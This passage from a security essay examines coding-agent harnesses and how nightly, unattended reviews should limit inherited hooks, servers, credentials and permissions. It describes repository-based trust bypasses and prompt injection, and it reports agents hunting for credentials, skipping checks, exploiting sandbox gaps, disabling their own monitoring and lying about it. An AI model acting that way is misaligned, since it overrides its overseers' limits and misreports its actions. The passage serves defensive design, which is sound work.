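Another bypass became public on the same day as the Gemini CLI advisory. Claude Code used a file in the repository to help determine which folder a trust decision covered, but didn't check the file's contents. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an attacker could therefore make a malicious repository appear to be a folder the developer had already trusted, and its hooks would run immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's location.

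Utevsky lists two earlier flaws with a similar origin. In one, which Anthropic fixed in 2025, a project's MCP servers could start before the trust dialog appeared. In the other, a project's settings could redirect traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic to an attacker. Anthropic fixed each flaw separately, but Utevsky argues that it should review every setting a project can supply. In 2023, glibc's developers similarly stopped repairing individual filters and made privileged programs ignore whole features.

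### After trust, before the first prompt

Even a developer who makes an informed decision to accept the trust dialog may still not know what will run as a result. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes tests of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during the time between the trust decision and the developer's first request.

Codex has a second check for hooks. After trusting a project, the user must also review each hook's exact definition, and must review it again if it changes. The review covers only the definition, so an approved hook can still run a harmful script.

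Datadog's researchers looked for a way to run code without a hook and found that Codex started a trusted project's MCP servers without a second review. The servers ran as soon as the project opened, even if the agent never used them. A project's environment settings could have a similar effect in Claude Code.

Datadog doubts that blocking particular variables would solve this. Any program can treat a variable as an instruction to load code, so "a denylist of familiar variable names will always be incomplete". Sudo's manual gives nearly the same reason for preferring an allowlist.

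Datadog sells a product that detects such attacks, but the threat is real. Microsoft described a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, whose code then ran in their editor. A developer who expects a job interview has a strong reason to agree to trust the project. Malicious software packages have also added start-up hooks to Claude Code projects.

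In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed GitSpawn, a weakness in many coding agents. A repository could replace a helper program that the agent normally runs with an attacker's program, which the agent would start before any authentication or safety check. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reported that fixes were available for Goose, Claude Code and Cursor by the time of the disclosure. It listed Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build as still vulnerable, and a second method still worked against Claude Code.

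### Where a person would have made a difference

These cases fit the kinds of failure known from Unix fairly well, if we treat a recorded trust decision as the equivalent of the kernel's marker for borrowed authority. The table also shows whether a person at the keyboard could have stopped each attack.

| Flaw | Kind of sanitization failure | What a person at the keyboard could have done |
|---|---|---|
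| Gemini CLI, automatic trust | Marker not consulted | Refuse to trust the folder |
| Gemini CLI, allowlist in --yolo mode | Faulty filter | Interrupt the run, if quick enough |
| TrustFall in a pipeline | Marker not consulted | Refuse to trust the folder |
| TrustFall at the desk | Incomplete list | Refuse, but most dialogs gave little reason to |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Input used before the check | Nothing, because no dialog appeared |
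| CVE-2026-40068 | Input used before the check | Nothing, because no dialog appeared |
| Datadog's tests | Incomplete list | Refuse to trust the project at all |
| GitSpawn | Input used before the check | Nothing once the agent had started |

"Incomplete list" means the harness restricted some dangerous parts of a project's configuration but not others. For example, Claude Code's red warning covered the setting that turns off permission checks but not the settings that approve MCP servers.

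Having a person present would have helped most with the two pipeline flaws, because an interactive run would have shown a trust dialog, but even then the benefit depends on what the dialog contains. Google's current version lists the commands, hooks, servers and skills it finds in a folder and highlights dangerous settings, so a maintainer could see that a pull request described as a spelling fix also adds a server. With Claude Code's dialog at the time of TrustFall, the maintainer would have had to judge the folder without that information.

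Watching the run would have added little in the other cases. For example, The Hacker News described a flaw in Cursor's code editor alongside the Gemini CLI advisory. When a developer asked the agent to explain an unfamiliar project, the project's instructions could lead the agent to run a routine Git operation that triggered hidden code. The request was harmless, and the developer would have seen nothing unusual. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

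Even the pipeline flaws could have been prevented without a person watching, since a harness that refuses untrusted folders by default gives the same protection as a developer who declines to trust them. After Google's fix, Gemini CLI still ran unattended in pipelines, but it no longer loaded a stranger's configuration unless a maintainer had chosen to allow it.

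## Which inputs an unattended agent should refuse to inherit

After Google's fix, maintainers who use Gemini CLI have to decide whether to trust a folder, but they still accept or reject the whole folder. Treating each inherited input separately would be safer, because some inputs can start programs while others only suggest how to write code, and different people have checked them at different times.

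A nightly job can refuse an input and start as if the input didn't exist. It can also pin the input, accepting only the exact version that someone reviewed. Alternatively, the maintainers can pass the input explicitly by naming it in the job's definition, but this protects the run only if a stranger can't edit that definition.

### Hooks and MCP servers

Hooks and MCP servers are the most powerful things a project can supply, because the harness starts them without a tool call. Whoever merged those on the default branch had a chance to review them, but nobody has reviewed the ones in a new pull request.

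A headless run of Claude Code uses both, even in a folder nobody has trusted. Some other project settings take effect only after someone trusts that exact folder. These include the project's rules for allowing tool calls, and any hooks or MCP servers defined inside a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work. This distinction is hard to justify on security grounds, since a hook in the project's main settings file can do as much damage as one in a subagent.

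Maintainers can exclude a project's hooks and servers with bare mode, or with the option --setting-sources user, which makes Claude Code ignore the project's settings files and its list of MCP servers. Command-line settings outrank the project's, which outrank the user's, so maintainers have to turn hooks off on the command line. If they do it only in the user's settings, the project can turn hooks back on. They can also reject MCP servers by name, but the project's author chose the names, so this only stops servers the maintainers already know about.

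Codex refuses more. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it ignores an untrusted project's settings, hooks and command rules but still loads the user's and the system's own configuration. Datadog Security Labs dates the restriction on hooks and command rules to version 0.122.0. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has also had a review step for each hook's definition, which records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex skips any hook whose current version nobody has reviewed, including hooks that come with a plugin.

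Skipping a hook can be unsafe, because some hooks block dangerous tool calls. If a maintainer edits such a hook in the afternoon and nobody reviews the new version, the nightly run goes ahead without it. Codex's managed hooks avoid this problem. Administrators deliver them outside the repository, users can't turn them off, and a further setting makes Codex ignore all other hooks. Managed hooks suit a nightly job better than the option that skips hook review, which OpenAI intends for automation whose hooks have already been vetted elsewhere.

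A review may also need an MCP server, for example to look up a related bug report. The maintainers can name the server when they start the run, but they should check that it loaded, because Claude Code leaves out a server with an invalid definition and the run can still finish normally. In Codex, maintainers can mark a server as required, so that a headless run stops with an error if the server fails to start.

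### Environment variables and helper commands

An unattended run gets environment variables from the program that started it, and a project can add more through its settings or a .env file. These variables can contain passwords, redirect network traffic or change which programs run. Whoever set up the machine usually chose its variables, perhaps years before anyone ran an agent there. The project's variables got whatever review its other files got.

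In a supervised session, Claude Code waits for the developer to trust the folder before it applies most of the project's variables, according to Anthropic. Headless runs and bare mode apply them without a trust decision. Claude Code always ignores a few variables, such as those that would send usage data to another destination, but this denylist has the weakness Datadog pointed out. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* reports tests on Claude Code 2.1.185, which is well behind the current version, so the path Datadog used may no longer work.

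Refusing every environment variable would break most builds, since programs need at least PATH to find other programs. Codex can start each command with no inherited variables, or with a small core set, and then add those the user names, much as sudo's env_reset does. It can also filter out variables whose names contain words such as KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter is useful as a second check, but it would miss a database password stored under a different name. An explicit list of allowed variables is safer, and if someone leaves out one that the build needs, the tests fail and the maintainers find out.

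Helper commands are commands in a settings file that the harness runs to obtain something it needs, such as a fresh login to a cloud service. A stranger who supplies the file therefore also chooses the command. In bare mode, Claude Code accepts the helper that fetches its API key only from settings passed on the command line, but it still accepts some other helpers from the project's settings, including one that renews an Amazon Web Services login.

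Bare mode therefore doesn't make a stranger's folder safe to start in. Maintainers can fix this by adding --setting-sources user, which stops Claude Code from reading the settings files that contain the variables and helpers. Unless Anthropic changes this behaviour before bare mode becomes the default, an ordinary headless run will still take both from the project.

Even a trusted project can't change where Codex sends its requests, how it logs in or which command it runs to notify the user. Codex ignores any such project setting and prints a warning at start-up. This is sensible because hardly any project needs to control these settings, and one that does loses little, since users can put them in their own configuration.

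### Instruction files, skills and plugins

An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, describes a project's conventions and how to run its tests. The harness adds the file's text to the model's input. Anthropic points out that the file influences what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code permits.

That is less reassuring in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews the tool calls. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends this classifier the text of CLAUDE.md but leaves out the results of tool calls, so that hostile text in a file can't mislead it directly. The text of a stranger's instruction file can therefore reach both the agent and the classifier if the harness loads the file as configuration, but it reaches only the agent if the agent opens the file while reviewing the code.

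An agent without instructions may run the wrong tests or complain about a style the project chose deliberately. The nightly job should therefore use the instructions on the default branch, which the maintainers have reviewed. If a pull request changes the instructions, the agent can review that change as it would any other, without following it.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin is a package that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers. People often install both from strangers. Datadog Security Labs found a malicious skill called Clawsights in circulation, presented as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. It also showed that a skill in a repository could run commands before the model received the skill's text, so even a model trained to recognise malicious instructions could not have stopped them.

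In bare mode, Claude Code skips plugins and most skills, but it still loads skills from folders that the user adds on the command line. Maintainers who add a stranger's code this way, as a second folder, to keep out its hooks will still load its skills. Claude Code doesn't load those skills if the maintainers list the folder in a settings file instead, or if they use --setting-sources user.

If the review needs a plugin or skill, the maintainers should pin it to a version someone has read, because an automatic update would otherwise replace reviewed code with unreviewed code. The same caution applies to mods, Anthropic's term for extensions that can answer permission checks themselves. An installed mod can approve a call that the maintainers' own rules deny when the run uses only an API key and the machine has no managed settings (settings an organisation deploys and users can't override).

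### Saved permission rules

When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in a local settings file. The rule applies to every later session in that repository, including those in subfolders and worktrees (extra working copies of the repository). The developer approved the command while watching a particular task and probably wasn't thinking about a scheduled job that might use the rule months later.

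An unattended job inherits the local file's rule if it runs in the developer's own copy of the repository, because Claude Code normally applies that file's rules without a trust decision. A fresh copy on a build machine doesn't contain the file.

Nightly jobs should refuse saved approvals and use a short list of allowed commands written for the task. Claude Code combines allow rules from different settings files, so adding a narrow list doesn't remove a broad old one. The maintainers also have to exclude the files that contain the old rules, or start from a clean machine. Any command they forget to list will fail, which is inconvenient but easy to correct the next day.

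Claude Code's auto mode removes some of the risk by suspending rules broad enough to allow almost any code to run, such as those that permit every shell command or any script in a given language. Narrow rules, such as one for a single test command, remain in force, and the broad ones return when the session leaves auto mode. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has also prevented a project's settings from selecting the mode that skips permission checks.

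An unattended agent should, by contrast, inherit rules that block tool calls, since losing them makes a run less safe. These rules can be lost by accident. If a settings file contains a syntax error, an interactive session shows a dialog, but a headless run skips the file and continues, so a misplaced comma could remove every blocking rule in it. Codex also has an automation option that ignores the user's and the project's command rules, including any that block commands. Maintainers should put essential blocking rules in managed settings or pass them to each run.

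### Recorded trust and later changes

Workspace trust covers more than the files a developer saw when granting it. Claude Code records the decision for the whole repository, including its worktrees but not other repositories nested inside it. So a developer who opens a stranger's pull request as a worktree of a repository they already trust sees no new trust dialog. The dialog does appear if they download the pull request into a separate folder, as the developer in the daytime example does.

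Google's Gemini CLI lets users trust a parent folder and everything below it. If the program is connected to a code editor, the editor's trust setting overrides the saved one.

Recorded trust can also become outdated. Suppose a developer trusts a harmless project in January, and in March someone with write access or a stolen password changes the project's configuration to start a different program. When the developer downloads the latest version and opens the agent, the agent runs the new program under the old approval. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which software checks something once and later uses it without checking whether it has changed.

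In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each started a changed MCP server without a new approval. Its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* also lists nine more routes around approval in Claude Code, some of which led to code execution. The makers of all three tools closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability, and Google called it intended.

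Anthropic held that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, and that developers should rely on their usual code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI worried that asking users to renew their trust after each change would tire them, especially if several tools did so. Mindgard replied that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a forty-file pull request, particularly if they don't know that the word determines which program starts. It also argued that these settings often stay the same for months, so extra prompts would be rare.

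Mindgard's answer to the fatigue argument seems right, since people are unlikely to get used to a prompt that appears a few times a year. Other products already show such prompts. Cursor used to tie approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so the program behind the name could change unnoticed. Cursor released a fix thirteen days after the security company Check Point reported the flaw, and Check Point made the flaw public in August 2025. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code asks users to confirm again that they trust an MCP server when its configuration changes.

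Anthropic's argument is stronger for a private repository where several people review every change. But it relies on code review to protect something the trust dialog doesn't mention. If the dialog really grants approval for all future contributors, its text should make that clear.

Mindgard proposes that the harness store hashes of the relevant files when the user approves them, check the files against those hashes at the start of each session and show the user any changes. Unlike Codex's check on hooks, this check would cover the scripts and other files that the configuration refers to. The harness would still have to find all of these files, including any scripts called by other scripts.

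In an unattended run, nobody can review the differences, so if a file's hash has changed, the harness has to stop or leave the file out. If it stops, a legitimate update merged at five in the afternoon would halt the job until morning, unless whoever merged it also approved the new version for the job. The maintainers could instead pin the configuration to a particular commit, a recorded state of the repository. That also fixes the contents of every script in the repository, but not of any packages the run downloads.

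Setting Gemini CLI's trust variable in a workflow has the same weakness as old recorded trust, because the approval isn't tied to any particular contents. When the trust feature is on, a headless run either stops or trusts everything. It can't use the restricted mode that Gemini CLI offers in interactive sessions. That mode ignores the project's settings file, variables and MCP servers, along with all custom commands, including the user's own. It also asks before every tool call, stops loading extra files into the model's context automatically, and blocks changes to extensions.

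### Memory and resumed sessions

Some agents save notes for later sessions, such as how to start a test server, but usually nobody checks them. If an agent copied a misleading sentence from a stranger's bug report into its notes, the sentence could affect later runs that never opened the report. A nightly review loses little by ignoring the notes, since the agent can work most of them out again and the maintainers can put anything important in the instruction file. Claude Code's bare mode skips these notes.

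A resumed session brings back much more, including what the agent read earlier and what the user told it. In auto mode, the classifier that decides which tool calls to allow treats a user's earlier message as approval if it named the specific action. That approval normally covers one action, but users can word it as a standing permission. The classifier also enforces limits that users state, such as not deploying before a review. If the harness shortens a long conversation to save space, it may remove the message that set the limit.

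Resuming a session can also finish work that someone meant to stop. If an operator ends a headless run mid-turn with the standard termination signal, Claude Code continues that turn when the session resumes.

OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* shows a good reason to resume a session: one run reviews a change, and the next continues the conversation to fix the problems the first found. But a job that resumes whichever session is most recent may pick up the wrong one, especially on a shared machine. The nightly review should start a new session each time and receive any earlier findings as a file. If it has to resume, it should name a session that the same job created for the same pull request. Codex can also run without saving its session to disk, which leaves nothing for a later job to resume.

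### The developer's own credentials

A developer's credentials are often the most valuable thing a run inherits. The developer or their employer approved them for all of the developer's work, which is far more than reviewing one pull request. A headless run of Codex uses the developer's saved login by default. Claude Code's bare mode doesn't read saved subscription logins or the system's password store, so the job needs its own API key. When bare mode becomes the default, scripts that depend on a saved login will stop working unless Anthropic changes this behavior.

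An unattended job should run under a separate account or on a temporary machine, because a separate model key doesn't protect the rest of the developer's account. Bare mode limits how Claude Code itself logs in, but a shell command can still read any other keys the account can access. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects only in disposable environments without sensitive credentials, and compares trusting a project to running its set-up script.

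Even the job's own credentials need care. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains why the company wanted the agents in its Agentic Workflows to have no access to secrets. On an ordinary GitHub build machine, tokens and keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process can see. An agent misled by prompt injection could find them and publish them in a comment.

OpenAI warns against giving a whole job access to the model's API key if the job runs code from the repository, because build scripts and tests could read the key. Its ready-made component for GitHub workflows passes requests through a proxy, a separate program that holds the key. Anthropic says Claude Code's cloud sessions also use a proxy, with a limited credential inside the sandbox. Such a proxy can keep the agent from copying the key, but a misled agent could still use the service behind the proxy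 during the run.

### The nightly review, input by input

The table shows how these decisions apply to the nightly review, assuming the maintainers start the agent in their own folder on a fresh machine and provide the stranger's code only as files to read.

| Input | Who checked it, and when | Decision | What the maintainers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks and MCP servers in the pull request | Nobody yet | Refuse | Changes to them go untested |
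| The maintainers' hooks and MCP servers | Reviewers, when they merged them | Pass explicitly | Someone has to update the job when they change |
| Variables in the pull request's settings or .env file | Nobody yet | Refuse | Tests that need a new variable fail |
| The build machine's variables | Whoever set up the machine | Pass only named ones | Some set-up work |
| Helper commands in the pull request | Nobody yet | Refuse | Almost nothing, since the job has its own key |
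| Instruction file | Reviewers, for the default branch | Pin to the default branch | New instructions apply only after merging |
| Skills and plugins | Their publishers, and perhaps the maintainers | Pin the few that the review needs | Updates arrive later |
| Saved allow rules | One developer, during another task | Refuse and pass a short list | Unlisted commands fail |
| The maintainers' rules refusing tool calls | The maintainers | Pass explicitly | Nothing |
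| Recorded trust | One developer, for older files | Refuse and pin the configuration | Someone has to approve each new version |
| Memory and earlier sessions | Usually nobody | Refuse | The agent repeats some work |
| A developer's credentials | The developer, for their own work | Refuse and issue narrow ones | The maintainers have more keys to manage |

Most of these decisions would be the same if a developer ran the review at the keyboard. Watching the terminal doesn't make a stranger's helper command safer, and the developer's saved approvals are just as old. But a developer who is present could read a new MCP server's definition and allow it, whereas the maintainers have to decide before a nightly run or do without the server.

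Running the tests executes the stranger's code no matter what the agent inherits, so it needs a separate arrangement. OpenAI's example of automatic repair splits the credentials between two jobs, much as GitHub suggests. The first job runs Codex and can read the repository but not change it, and its download step doesn't leave a repository token in the folder. The second job, which can write to the repository but doesn't have the model key, opens a pull request with the agent's saved changes.

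Later steps in a job can also inherit whatever the agent changed on the machine, so OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* recommends making the agent the last step. It also suggests limiting who can start the workflow and checking pull requests for hidden text before the agent reads them.

The maintainers should also test whether the exclusions work, because a filter can fail to run, as FreeBSD's users found with telnetd. At the start of a headless run, Claude Code can report the tools, MCP servers and plugins it has loaded. The job can compare this report with the expected list and stop if it finds anything extra. To test the exclusion of hooks, the maintainers could open a pull request containing a harmless hook and confirm that it never runs.

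## What an agent may do when nobody can answer a permission prompt

Input rules can keep a stranger's hooks and servers out of the nightly review, but the agent may still request a tool call that nobody approved in advance. Suppose the tests fail because a package is missing, and the agent tries to install it. During the day, the developer would answer the permission prompt. When nobody is there to answer, the harness can refuse the call and let the run continue, stop the run, hold the call until someone is available, use a classifier to approve or refuse it, or allow every call and rely on a sandbox to limit the damage.

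### Refuse and continue

Claude Code's headless runs start in Manual mode and refuse any tool call that still needs approval. The run then continues, so an agent that was refused permission to run tests, for example, can review the code and report that the tests didn't run.

A headless run may also have a permission host, a program that answers permission requests for the harness. If the host forwards requests to a maintainer's phone, the job could sit idle until the maintainer wakes up. Anthropic offers the option `--permission-prompts none` for this situation. Claude Code then skips the host and refuses any call that would have needed a prompt, unless a hook allows it. It also removes the tools for asking the user questions and sends the model a message that nobody can approve the request and that it shouldn't try again. Without a host, Claude Code refuses these calls anyway, but the option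 still keeps the model from repeating them.

Anthropic suggests the dontAsk mode for locked-down pipelines. It allows read-only commands, file reads inside the working folders, and whatever the maintainers' allow rules cover. If a rule requires asking a person before a certain command, dontAsk refuses that command. A few tools stay off even when an allow rule names them, because they can't work without a person's answer. Maintainers can instead combine --permission-prompts none with auto mode, so that the classifier decides first and the harness refuses only what would still have prompted. Because dontAsk has no classifier, maintainers can largely predict the outcome from their own list of rules.

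Refusing an agent's tool calls prevents some useful work, and a maintainer who reads a favourable review in the morning may not realise that the agent never ran the tests. Claude Code can list the refused calls in its final output, and the job should copy that list into the review.

Refusing a call can also leave a task half done. An agent might take a server out of service to repair it, and the harness might then block the call that would put it back. For such tasks, the maintainers should allow or refuse the whole sequence of calls.

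### Stop the run

Anthropic's harness for auto mode used to end an unattended run when the classifier kept blocking the agent's actions. According to the company's March 2026 account, the limit was three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic called this limit a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want.

The limits still exist, but their effect has changed. When an interactive session reaches one, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. A headless run with no permission host has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which is a fair reason not to abandon an overnight run. But the unattended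 run then lacks the human check that a supervised session still has. Manual mode and dontAsk have no such limit because no classifier reviews their calls.

Anthropic takes a stricter approach when it tests its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or tries to escape it. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Stopping makes more sense here than when an agent asks to install a missing package, because the behavior is itself alarming.

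A run may also need to stop when no single action looks dangerous. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. It includes a circuit breaker that hands the problem to a person after repeated refusals, after repeated failed repairs of the same component, or when a change doesn't help with the fault that prompted it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere, and each restart makes things worse. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

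Stopping a run loses the work it would have finished and can leave changes half made. A stranger could also trigger a stop on purpose with text that leads the agent to make blocked calls. For the nightly review, a stop would mean only a missing review.

### Hold the call for a person

In Podala Narasimha's design, tool calls pass through a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools. When a call needs approval, the gateway suspends it and shows a human reviewer the name of whoever requested the task, the stated reason, the exact values in the call and a preview of the change. The approval expires and applies only to that tool with those values, so an agent can't use approval for one restart to carry out another.

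Expiry of permission requests matters more overnight than by day. A maintainer might approve a command at 8 a.m. that the agent requested at 1 a.m., and colleagues may have changed the repository in between. The harness should at least check that nothing relevant has changed before running it. A long queue of old requests would also lead to more of the careless approvals that frequent prompts already produce.

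Claude Code has a small version of this arrangement for commands that would delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder. In auto mode, and in the mode that skips permission checks, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code blocks the command and sends the model instructions on what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

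With a countdown, the harness doesn't have to detect in advance whether anyone is there. It shows the prompt briefly and denies the request if nobody answers. Someone who has gone to lunch will miss a two-minute prompt, but the worst result is that a folder doesn't get deleted.

An agent often doesn't need to suspend its run while it waits for approval. Podala Narasimha recommends giving agents a way to propose each change as well as a way to make it, so that an agent without approval can open a pull request and finish its run. A person then reviews the complete proposal in the morning.

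### Let a classifier decide

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then lets through read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. As Anthropic described the design in March, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If this first pass flags a call, a second pass reasons about it at length. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision.

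Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into hard blocks, which nothing overrides, and soft blocks, which a listed exception or the user's explicit request can lift. A request to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. In an unattended run, the job's written instructions are usually the only request available to the classifier, so "review this pull request" is a safer instruction than "deal with this pull request".

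Some of the default rules suit the nightly review. The classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from posting comments that act as commands to other automated systems. However, it normally lets the agent push code to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the default branch. That is convenient for a developer who asked for a fix, but a review job has no reason to push anything. A token that can't change code prevents any push, including one that a rule against push commands would miss because the agent wrote the command differently.

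Auto mode also gives unattended runs less protection against reads outside the working folders. In an interactive session, the first time the agent's file tools attempt such a read, the user gets a prompt and can block these reads from then on. A headless run in auto mode reads the file without asking. Maintainers can prevent this with a setting that makes the file tools refuse these reads in every mode.

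### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's main error rates on three sets of actions. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

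The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday work, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Later tests gave different results. In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Some of those cases came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement is less likely to be specific to known attacks.

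Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure. In a test on 128 ambiguous scenarios about deploying and running software, auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the risky changes were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets these through because developers can review them in version control. That works for source code, but less well when another system acts on an edited file before anyone has looked at it.

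An illustrative calculation shows what these rates could mean over 1,000 nightly runs. Assume that in 2 percent of runs the agent attempts one action it has no authority for. This share is invented, and a job that reads strangers' text might have a higher one. The expected number of missed actions is the number of runs, times the share with an attempt, times the miss rate:

| Test that supplies the miss rate | Miss rate | Missed actions in 1,000 runs |
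|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% | 1.1 |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | 1.4 |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | 2.2 |
| Real actions beyond the user's request | 17% | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous deployment scenarios | 81% | 16.2 |

Allowing every call would let all 20 attempts through, while refusing every unapproved call would block every one that needs approval. The result varies about fifteenfold depending on the test, so maintainers whose jobs resemble the ambiguous scenarios shouldn't rely on the 17 percent figure.

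If 0.4 percent of tool calls are wrongly blocked and each run makes 50 calls, 1,000 runs produce 200 mistaken blocks. If the errors are independent, about 18 percent of runs contain at least one. A nightly job that stopped at the first block would therefore fail almost one night in five because of a mistaken block, while a job that continued would usually lose only one tool call. The company Gusto reported classifier refusals in about 10 percent of its sessions, but that figure includes correct refusals.

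Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 5.83 percent of the attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode, compared with 19.03 percent in Full Access mode. Auto-review therefore stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

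No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test can't show how much the classifier contributed. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and it published the comparison shortly after OpenAI updated Auto-review.

### Allow everything inside a sandbox

The remaining option is to approve every call and limit what the calls can reach. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all prompts and safety checks, although rules that forbid a call still apply. Anthropic says to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access. The agent can then install its missing package without waiting for an answer, if the machine has a copy.

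A sandbox takes work to set up because each new thing the agent needs from the network or the host machine requires another opening, and each opening weakens the isolation. Auto mode reduces this work by combining a sandbox with the classifier. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent names the addresses a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and an approved list applies only to that command.

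A sandbox protects what is outside it, but a sandboxed command can still delete the working folder. If the sandbox contains a repository token and can reach GitHub, the agent can do whatever the token permits there. The nightly review's most damaging actions are on GitHub, so a sandbox around the build machine wouldn't prevent them.

A sandbox can also allow exceptions by design. Claude Code's default settings let the agent retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypassPermissions mode the retry can go ahead without a prompt. Maintainers who use that mode and rely on the sandbox to contain the agent therefore need the strict sandbox setting, which turns off the retry. Anthropic also found, in a review of recent internal evaluations, that models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

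Claude Code's cloud sessions, which can run on machines that Anthropic hosts, ignore bypassPermissions in settings files, so a repository can't use its own settings to start a session without permission checks. They also silently ignore the strict dontAsk mode in those files. A team that moves a locked-down job to the cloud could therefore lose that protection, and should check which mode the session started in.

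### When the agent looks for another way

A refusal blocks one tool call, but the agent still has its task. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, one agent met a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Another failed a check before a deployment and tried again with an option that skipped the check. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped the attempt.

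No attacker misled these agents. Each treated an obstacle as a problem to solve, which is useful when the obstacle is a bug. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code tells the model to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. That instruction is sensible, but the model may not follow it.

More serious cases became public in October 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

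OpenAI described two cases that month in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. The error resembles the one behind most of the classifier's misses, since in both a general instruction was treated as consent to a specific act.

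Agents can also treat silence as consent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces. In one group of 67 scenarios, a simulated user pressed the agent to go ahead before the person responsible for the decision had answered. In one run, a release manager hadn't replied about a software update, but the agent treated the pending approval as granted and started the release.

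Most models resisted this pressure fairly well. One of the four AI judges that scored the tests found failures in 15.9 percent of these runs on average, well below the 47.1 percent average for all the study's risks. Failure rates ranged from zero for three models to 71.6 percent for the worst. Several of the models are now old, and an unattended run has no user urging the agent on, although a stranger's text could apply the same pressure. In the tests, the agent also had a tool that could finalise the decision. If the harness holds calls to such a tool until a person approves them, the agent can't finalise the decision alone, however it interprets the silence.

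If a rule blocks one command, an agent may still get the same result another way, but withholding a credential blocks most of these workarounds at once. Podala Narasimha treats a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign of an attempted prompt injection, so a job that collects many refusals should alert someone even if every one of those calls was blocked.

### Tiers by environment and reversibility

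An organisation doesn't have to handle every unanswered prompt the same way. Podala Narasimha sorts tool calls by what they do and where they do it, such as in staging (a test copy of the live system) or in production (the live system itself).

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as opening a pull request | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
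| Change something directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The table applies to both supervised and unattended runs, except in the cells that need approval. At night, actions in those cells are queued or refused. The forbidden cell is more strongly enforced, because Kubernetes itself rejects the deletion even if the agent gets around the gateway. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so the tiers are a reasoned proposal, without evidence yet that they reduce harm.

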